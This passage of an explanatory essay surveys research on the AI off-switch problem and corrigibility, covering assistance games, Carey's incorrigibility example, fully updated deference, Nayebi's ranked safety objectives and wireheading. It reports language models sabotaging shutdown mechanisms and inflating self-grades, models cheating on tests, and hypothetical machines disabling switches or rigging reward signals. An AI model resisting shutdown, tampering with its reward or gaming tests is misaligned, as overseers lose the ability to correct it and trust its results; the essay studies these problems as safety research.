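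If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove this in general: if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without reducing the payoff. Partial remedies are less dependable. In some games, a machine that always defers will almost never defer once it can send one extra message. In another version of the file game, telling Harriet her full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant ask less often.

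One defence of the original idea is that the assistant in these games bypasses Harriet only when this makes her better off on average. That is enough if the machine has the right payoffs. But people want an off-switch largely in case the designers got something like the payoffs wrong, and a machine that acts without asking removes that safeguard.

### Machines that don't value learning, or don't trust the answer

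The first of Neth's two objections to the theorem concerns the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on this applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead, and so may an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine will only approximate it. Neth points out that an agent with any doubt about its own updating should refuse free information in at least one situation.

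One reply is that designers should not build machines with unusual attitudes to risk, but Neth answers that many people are themselves sensitive to risk and may want machines to reflect that. A better reply is that if the switch carries out Harriet's decision automatically, Robbie does not need to update at all and only needs to expect her to make good decisions.

Neth's second objection is that Robbie may doubt Harriet's answer. He might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. With values from −10 to +90, a 2% chance of a misleading answer is enough to make him book without asking. Neth notes that Robbie would still be willing to listen to her, but he would then book regardless of what she said. Deferring therefore involves more than learning, because Robbie must also give up the option to ignore what he learns.

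The arithmetic is the same as for human error, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for, so Neth hasn't found a mistake in their theorem. He questions what it can guarantee. The game was meant to spare designers from having to specify Harriet's preferences correctly. But if her answers may mislead Robbie, whether he defers depends on his prior, and a correct prior may be just as hard to specify. Neth sees a general dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions allow interesting theorems, but the machines they describe may never exist, and little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover real machines.

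Neth worries most about irreversible decisions, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. The formula for tolerable error is somewhat reassuring here. Suppose Robbie is 99% sure that the plan is worth +100. If he thinks the remaining 1% is worth -100, he will stop asking people once their error rate passes 1%. If he thinks it is worth -5,000, he will keep asking until they are wrong about 34% of the time. So a very confident machine can still defer to quite unreliable people, but this again depends on its prior, which must give enough weight to the possible disaster.

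### Choices between things that don't compare

People can also look unreliable when they are not. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who first sends the robot a set of her past choices, from which it estimates her preferences. They simulated 1,000 such humans, each with 30 slightly noisy choices. Robots that tracked how uncertain their estimate was deferred in some cases, but a robot that kept only a single best estimate never did. The researchers conclude that designers should not use models that give only point predictions, as standard neural networks do.

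*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) covers choices that involve more than one standard. Suppose Harriet cares about both comfort and cost, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. If a form makes her pick one of two hotels, she may choose the comfortable one today and the cheap one tomorrow. The change looks like an error to Robbie, and errors give him less reason to defer to her. Developers commonly collect preference data for chatbots in this way, by asking people which of two answers is better.

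The remedy is to let Harriet reply that she can't compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational, no other choice is then clearly better for Robbie than deferring to her. This result is slightly weaker than the original theorem, because Robbie may also be unable to compare his own options.

### If the game goes on

The off-switch game ends as soon as Harriet decides. Rohin Shah objects that in reality a robot that stays on can keep helping, which changes its incentives. It might disable the switch, avoid risky actions while watching Harriet until it understands why she wanted to turn it off, and then act well.

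Suppose that Robbie's later work would be worth another 10 to Harriet, and that switching him off ends it for good. Asking about the hotel is now worth 18 + 0.6 × 10 = 24, because he loses the later work whenever she refuses. If he could learn just as much by watching her, disabling the switch first would be worth 28. The difference arises partly because Harriet can only approve the booking or shut him down. If she could refuse the hotel and leave him running, asking would also be worth 28.

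Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information. If he had another source, he might have reason to disable the switch and consult that source before deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a machine with a settled goal will treat human override as a drawback. It exempts machines that are uncertain about their goal and learn it from people, but adds that their deference still depends on what other sources of information they have.

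Shah doesn't think this would necessarily be bad, since a robot that does nothing until it knows how to help isn't a catastrophe. He thinks the really bad outcomes occur when the robot becomes confident of the wrong preferences.

### Why not simply forbid it?

Moshe Vardi suggested to Russell that, instead of relying on all these conditions, we could prohibit the machine from touching the switch. Russell's piranha-filled moat illustrates his objection, which he calls the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally cannot write a prohibition that stops it from doing that or something equivalent. He has the same worry about laws. As Shah summarises the book, a superintelligent machine working for one person would probably find behaviour that is antisocial but strictly legal, such as jumping queues. Shah is less worried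 about this if everyone has such a machine, because people might then keep punishing bad behaviour much as they do now. The off-switch game instead gives the machine an incentive to keep the switch working, so that it has no incentive to look for loopholes.

There is some evidence that telling a model to allow shutdown is not enough. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked on a series of tasks and learned that a shutdown would interrupt them. Some models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over user requests.

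Benavoli and colleagues propose something between a prohibition and an incentive, in which the robot's preferences would depend on Harriet's command. If she orders a shutdown, the robot ranks obeying above any result of its task. If she doesn't, it ranks staying on above any result. Its preferences have to depend on her command because a robot that always preferred to stay on would block the switch, and one that always preferred to be off would press it. The priority also has to be absolute, just as the first letter of a word takes priority over all later letters in alphabetical order, because an important enough task could outweigh any finite bonus for obeying.

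In their model, however, Harriet's command always reaches the robot. The ranking alone would not stop a robot from digging the moat, because nobody could then reach the switch to give the order it would have to obey. Russell's approach gives Robbie a reason not to dig, since the moat would cut him off from Harriet's answer, but only while he still expects to learn something from her.

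## Checking the machine's beliefs and its reward signal

Robbie defers to Harriet because he is unsure what she wants, and he becomes less unsure as he learns. Russell says that Robbie will eventually stop deferring altogether, and that this may be harmless or dangerous. If Robbie's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences, and her behaviour distinguishes them from the alternatives, he grows more accurate as he grows more certain. By the time he stops asking, he does what she would have done in his place, so she never wants to switch him off. But if his prior rules out her true preferences, he can become just as certain of something false.

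### Ten refusals

Russell's example again uses paperclips worth θ dollars and staples worth 1 − θ. Robbie is sure that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but it is actually worth 12 cents to her. He offers her four paperclips for one staple. The trade is worth 4θ − (1 − θ), or 5θ − 1, so she would lose 40 cents and refuses. She would have gained at every value Robbie thinks possible, so he can only treat her refusal as a mistake. Mistakes that cost more are rarer, so he shifts his belief towards 25 cents, the value at which refusing would cost her least.

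Russell gives no error rates. The table uses the noisily rational Harriet of the off-switch game, with β set at 25 cents.

| Value of a paperclip | Worth of the deal to Harriet | Chance that she refuses | Chance of ten refusals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents (ruled out) | −40 cents | 83% | 16% |
| 25 cents | +25 cents | 27% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 30 cents | +50 cents | 12% | 1 in 1.7 billion |

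Each refusal favours 25 cents over 30 by about 2.26 to 1, and ten refusals favour it by about 3,400 to 1. Robbie becomes confident because he only compares the prices on his list with each other. Even under the best-fitting price, Harriet's behaviour had only a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening. That ought to make him doubt the list, but applying Bayes' theorem to the listed prices doesn't lead him to consider others.

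Once he is sure the price is 25 cents, he thinks the trade would benefit Harriet and that she would wrongly refuse it 27% of the time. His incentive to defer is about −7 cents, so he makes the trade without asking, and she loses 40 cents each time. The harm a false belief does depends on the decision. In the original paperclip game, the same belief would do no harm, because making 90 staples is the best reply at either price.

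A wider range of prices would fix this example. Russell would even allow negative prices, in case Harriet stapled her finger as a child and would now pay someone to take staples away. But no single price can describe her preferences if she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. Robbie's model can also leave out something she cares about entirely. Suppose he has a list of what Harriet might care about in the climate, such as sea level, rainfall and hurricanes, and learns from her choices how much weight she gives each item. If the colour of the sky isn't on the list, he will turn the sky orange to improve the other items slightly.

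Russell's rule is never to rule out a preference that is logically possible. To follow it, Robbie would need a prior that allows for an unlimited number of unknown concerns. If the concerns Robbie knew about didn't explain Harriet's choices, he would infer that something was missing and try to work out what. Russell wrote in 2019 that he knew of "no working examples" of such a machine. Shah describes a possible design that starts with simple hypotheses and adds more complicated ones as the simple ones fail to explain the data. He thinks it could work in principle but may take too much computation, and he doesn't see how it would handle preferences that change over time.

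### An error in the machine's own code

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with that error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, which contributes 5% × −50 = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average however well she plays.

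Adding an off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot is sure that carrying on is worth at least 2, and shutting down is worth 0, so it would ignore the order. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can first ask for the safe action, then shut the robot down if it ignores her. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

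Even this fails if the robot can find a way to avoid the switch. Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes robots that work correctly shut down too. He also tries setting the reward to exactly what the robot would have expected from continuing. The robot is then indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so a trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it avoid the switch.

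The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey's robot would have obeyed the shutdown order if it had allowed a 10% chance that the sign in its formula was wrong. The human in his example errs less than 1% of the time, so the order would have been strong evidence of the error. But the designers would have had to anticipate that particular error. Carey argues that they would need to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

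He also criticises a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicted the human's choices. If the predictions were poor, it defers from then on. This would catch the Robbie who saw ten refusals, but it can fail if the robot's model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as a single action. The robot will see the human choose that "action" every time, conclude that its predictions are perfect, and then repeatedly carry out the bad one.

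People want an off-switch for when everything else has failed, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on a correct prior. He wants a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even when its other beliefs are wrong. He thinks an assistance game could include such a module, but he doesn't build one.

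### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a more general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that is unsure of its goal may do better to stay on and learn, like the robot Shah described, which disables its switch and watches Harriet. Once the machine has learned all it can, it acts as if it had a fixed objective. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

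Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that believes people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. The machine then rules out blue paperclips, and guessing between the other two options would achieve half of the possible value on average. If people would achieve more than half by themselves, the machine does better to let them switch it off than to guess. But it does better still to refuse, find out which of the two options is right and make only that. People then get what they want if it is one of the two, but if they want something else, they get a universe full of paperclips or staples.

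Designers can't easily solve this by stopping the machine from learning. The machine defers to people only if it believes their behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in the same article. Russell replied that the machine could only become certain of such a bad goal if its prior gave zero probability to everything else. He added that a small error in the prior might not matter, because a machine that achieved 99.9% of what people could have had would still do far better than people alone. He also asked what is wrong with a machine staying on only to watch, if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. If watching might do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line, the ordinary argument for deferring applies again.

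Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, the machine would do what people wanted, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off to correct the rule.

Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Shah also thinks the objection matters only if the machine's beliefs about the reward are wrong. If they are right, then by the time the machine has nothing left to learn, it should know that people don't like being killed. He calls it "quite a strong claim" that nobody can even write down a reasonable prior, but adds that a wrong model of how people behave could cause the same problem.

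Russell's 99.9% is a claim about results, and designers can't check it by counting how much of the prior they got right. The climate robot had almost everything on its list and still turned the sky orange. I think Yudkowsky's argument leaves the off-switch theorem intact, but it means people can't conclude from the theorem that deference will protect them from a bad prior.

### Ranking safety above the task

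*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result also presupposes a machine that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Other researchers have therefore looked for deference that doesn't rest on uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the machine five separate objectives, in order of priority:

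1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights enforce the ranking. Suppose the results of the task range from −10 to +10, and an irreversible step incurs the full impact penalty of 1. Weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A machine that acts without waiting for approval drops from +1 to −1 on the first objective and so loses 86 points. The most it could gain by lying, causing irreversible effects and doing the task better is 85. This works because the value of the task is limited, so no task can outweigh the need for approval.

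Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game such a machine always waits, even if it knows things the human doesn't or expects her to make mistakes. So it also waits when it shouldn't. In the file-deletion game, for example, an assistant that always asks but can't explain does worse than one that sometimes bypasses Harriet. A self-driving car built this way would wait for the toddler's approval. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi has to assume that the human shuts the machine down whenever, given what she knows, its plan is worse than doing nothing.

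The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. Among other things, it requires the safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round, where γ is the discount factor. That margin is always less than a quarter of the largest reward, so γ has to be below 1/9. The theorem covers only machines that give each round less than a ninth of the weight of the one before, and its upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

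### Taking over the reward signal

In experiments in the 1950s, rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward system in their brains. They kept pressing it without stopping to eat or drink until they collapsed. Researchers call this wireheading, and use the same word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

Russell explains why AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, couldn't tamper with its reward signal. Its world consists of 361 points on a board, and nothing it does can affect the code that decides who has won. He then imagines a more intelligent AlphaGo++ that wonders what its world runs on and concludes that a computer and other beings must exist. It communicates with them through patterns of stones and persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always wins. If people supply the reward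 through feedback, a capable enough machine would learn to control them.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse this with a "delusion box", a device that lets a machine rewrite whatever it observes. They consider four idealised machines, which respectively seek reward, a goal defined by observations, correct predictions and knowledge. The first three use the box. For instance, if the reward-seeker expects to earn half of the maximum reward without the box, it uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. The knowledge-seeker avoids using the box constantly, because fake observations teach it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau also argue that if something in the environment can alter the reward-seeker's code, the reward-seeker may behave like a machine whose only aim is to survive.

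Russell thinks it is a mistake to treat the reward signal as the reward itself. In an assistance game, the signal only provides information about how well the machine is doing for Harriet, so taking control of it destroys that information. Suppose Robbie can do one of two tasks, worth +10 and −10 to her, but doesn't know which is which. If Harriet tells him honestly, he does the good one and she gets 10. If he rigs the signal to approve of whatever he picks, he has to guess, and she gets 0 on average. Robbie therefore has no reason to rig the signal, though a machine designed to maximize approval itself would.

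This depends on Robbie understanding what a rigged signal means. Suppose answering him lowers Harriet's payoff by 1. If he understands the signal, he expects a payoff of 9 from asking and 0 from rigging, so he asks. If he mistakes rigged approval for her real opinion, he expects 10 from rigging, so he rigs the signal, but she still gets 0 on average.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show how a machine that tries to learn the true reward can make this mistake. Their chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to its being worth +1. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3, while a neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the program should avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to read +1, only the second hypothesis fits the reading. The program then assigns that hypothesis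 probability 1 and counts the loss as a success.

A program that knew exactly how its actions affected the sensor wouldn't be fooled, but Everitt and Hutter fear that this knowledge will be too hard to specify in most settings. They instead forbid any action after which the program's forecast of its sensor readings would disagree with its beliefs about what is valuable. Rigging the sensor makes a reading of +1 certain, but the program's beliefs about value give that reading only a 1/3 chance after a loss, so the rule forbids rigging. They prove that the rule removes the incentive to wirehead, but only for a program that takes one action and receives one reward. They leave open how to keep the program's forecasts consistent with its beliefs about value in general.

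Later work separates several ways of interfering with reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes changing the reward function directly from influencing the people whose feedback trains it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds a third way, manipulating the function's inputs. Influencing people is a particular problem for an assistance game, because Harriet's behaviour is Robbie's main source of evidence.

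*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested two small language models that graded their own work. When the grade determined the reward for writing summaries, Llama-3.1-8B gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its true score was about 0.05. It scored about 0.20 when the reward came from an outside measure. When the models' grades didn't affect the reward, they exaggerated less but remained overconfident about their summaries. The remedy was to take the reward signal out of the model's control, which is simpler than teaching the model what the signal means.

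Widely used models also game tests. In its Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026), the security startup Gray Swan reports that cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results are evidence that the danger is real, but they don't test Russell's remedy, because the models weren't designed to play assistance games.

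### Successors and purposes

Chapter 8 ends with two problems that Russell doesn't claim to have solved. The first is self-improvement. Suppose Robbie Mark I designs a more intelligent Mark II. Mark I has a good reason to pass on what he knows about Harriet's preferences, along with his uncertainty about them, since that should lead to a future she likes better. But because Mark II is more advanced, Mark I can't fully predict his behavior or easily confirm that the design will work as intended.

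The other problem is that nobody has clearly defined, in mathematical terms, what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. AlphaGo doesn't always act as if its purpose is to win at Go, though that purpose seems obvious. When it calculates that every move loses against perfect play, it picks more or less at random instead of setting a trap, and it sometimes makes mistakes that cost it the game. Russell says its behaviour might be identical to that of a machine whose purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game. It would be more accurate to say that AlphaGo is the product of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning. A theorem that begins "suppose the robot's purpose is to satisfy Harriet's preferences" therefore doesn't yet apply to any real machine.

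*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-authored with Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach that relies less on a machine's purpose. It calls for three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The proof would cover what the system does, regardless of its purpose. But it would depend on the model being accurate, and it would not rule out a side effect such as an orange sky if the specification didn't mention the sky.

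Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible machine and environment, whether the machine will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so practical guarantees may have to be time-limited. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded similar research in its Safeguarded AI programme, but at the end of 2026 the leading developers still judge their general-purpose models mainly by testing them.
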